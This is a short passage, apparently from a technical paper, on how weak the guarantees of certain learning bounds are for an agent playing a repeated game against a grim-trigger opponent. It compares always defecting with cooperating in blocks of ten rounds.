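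The published bounds guarantee much less to an agent that has to learn whether this hypothesis is true. Their framework requires the set of possible responses to an action to be the same after every history. Since the grim trigger defects after some histories, any true hypothesis about single rounds must allow for defection in reply to cooperation. Cooperating then guarantees a payoff of 0 and defecting guarantees 1/4, so an agent that always defects satisfies the bound.

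If the grim trigger reset every ten rounds, the agent could treat each block of ten as one decision. It could then learn to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 7.75 per block instead of 3.25 for defecting throughout.
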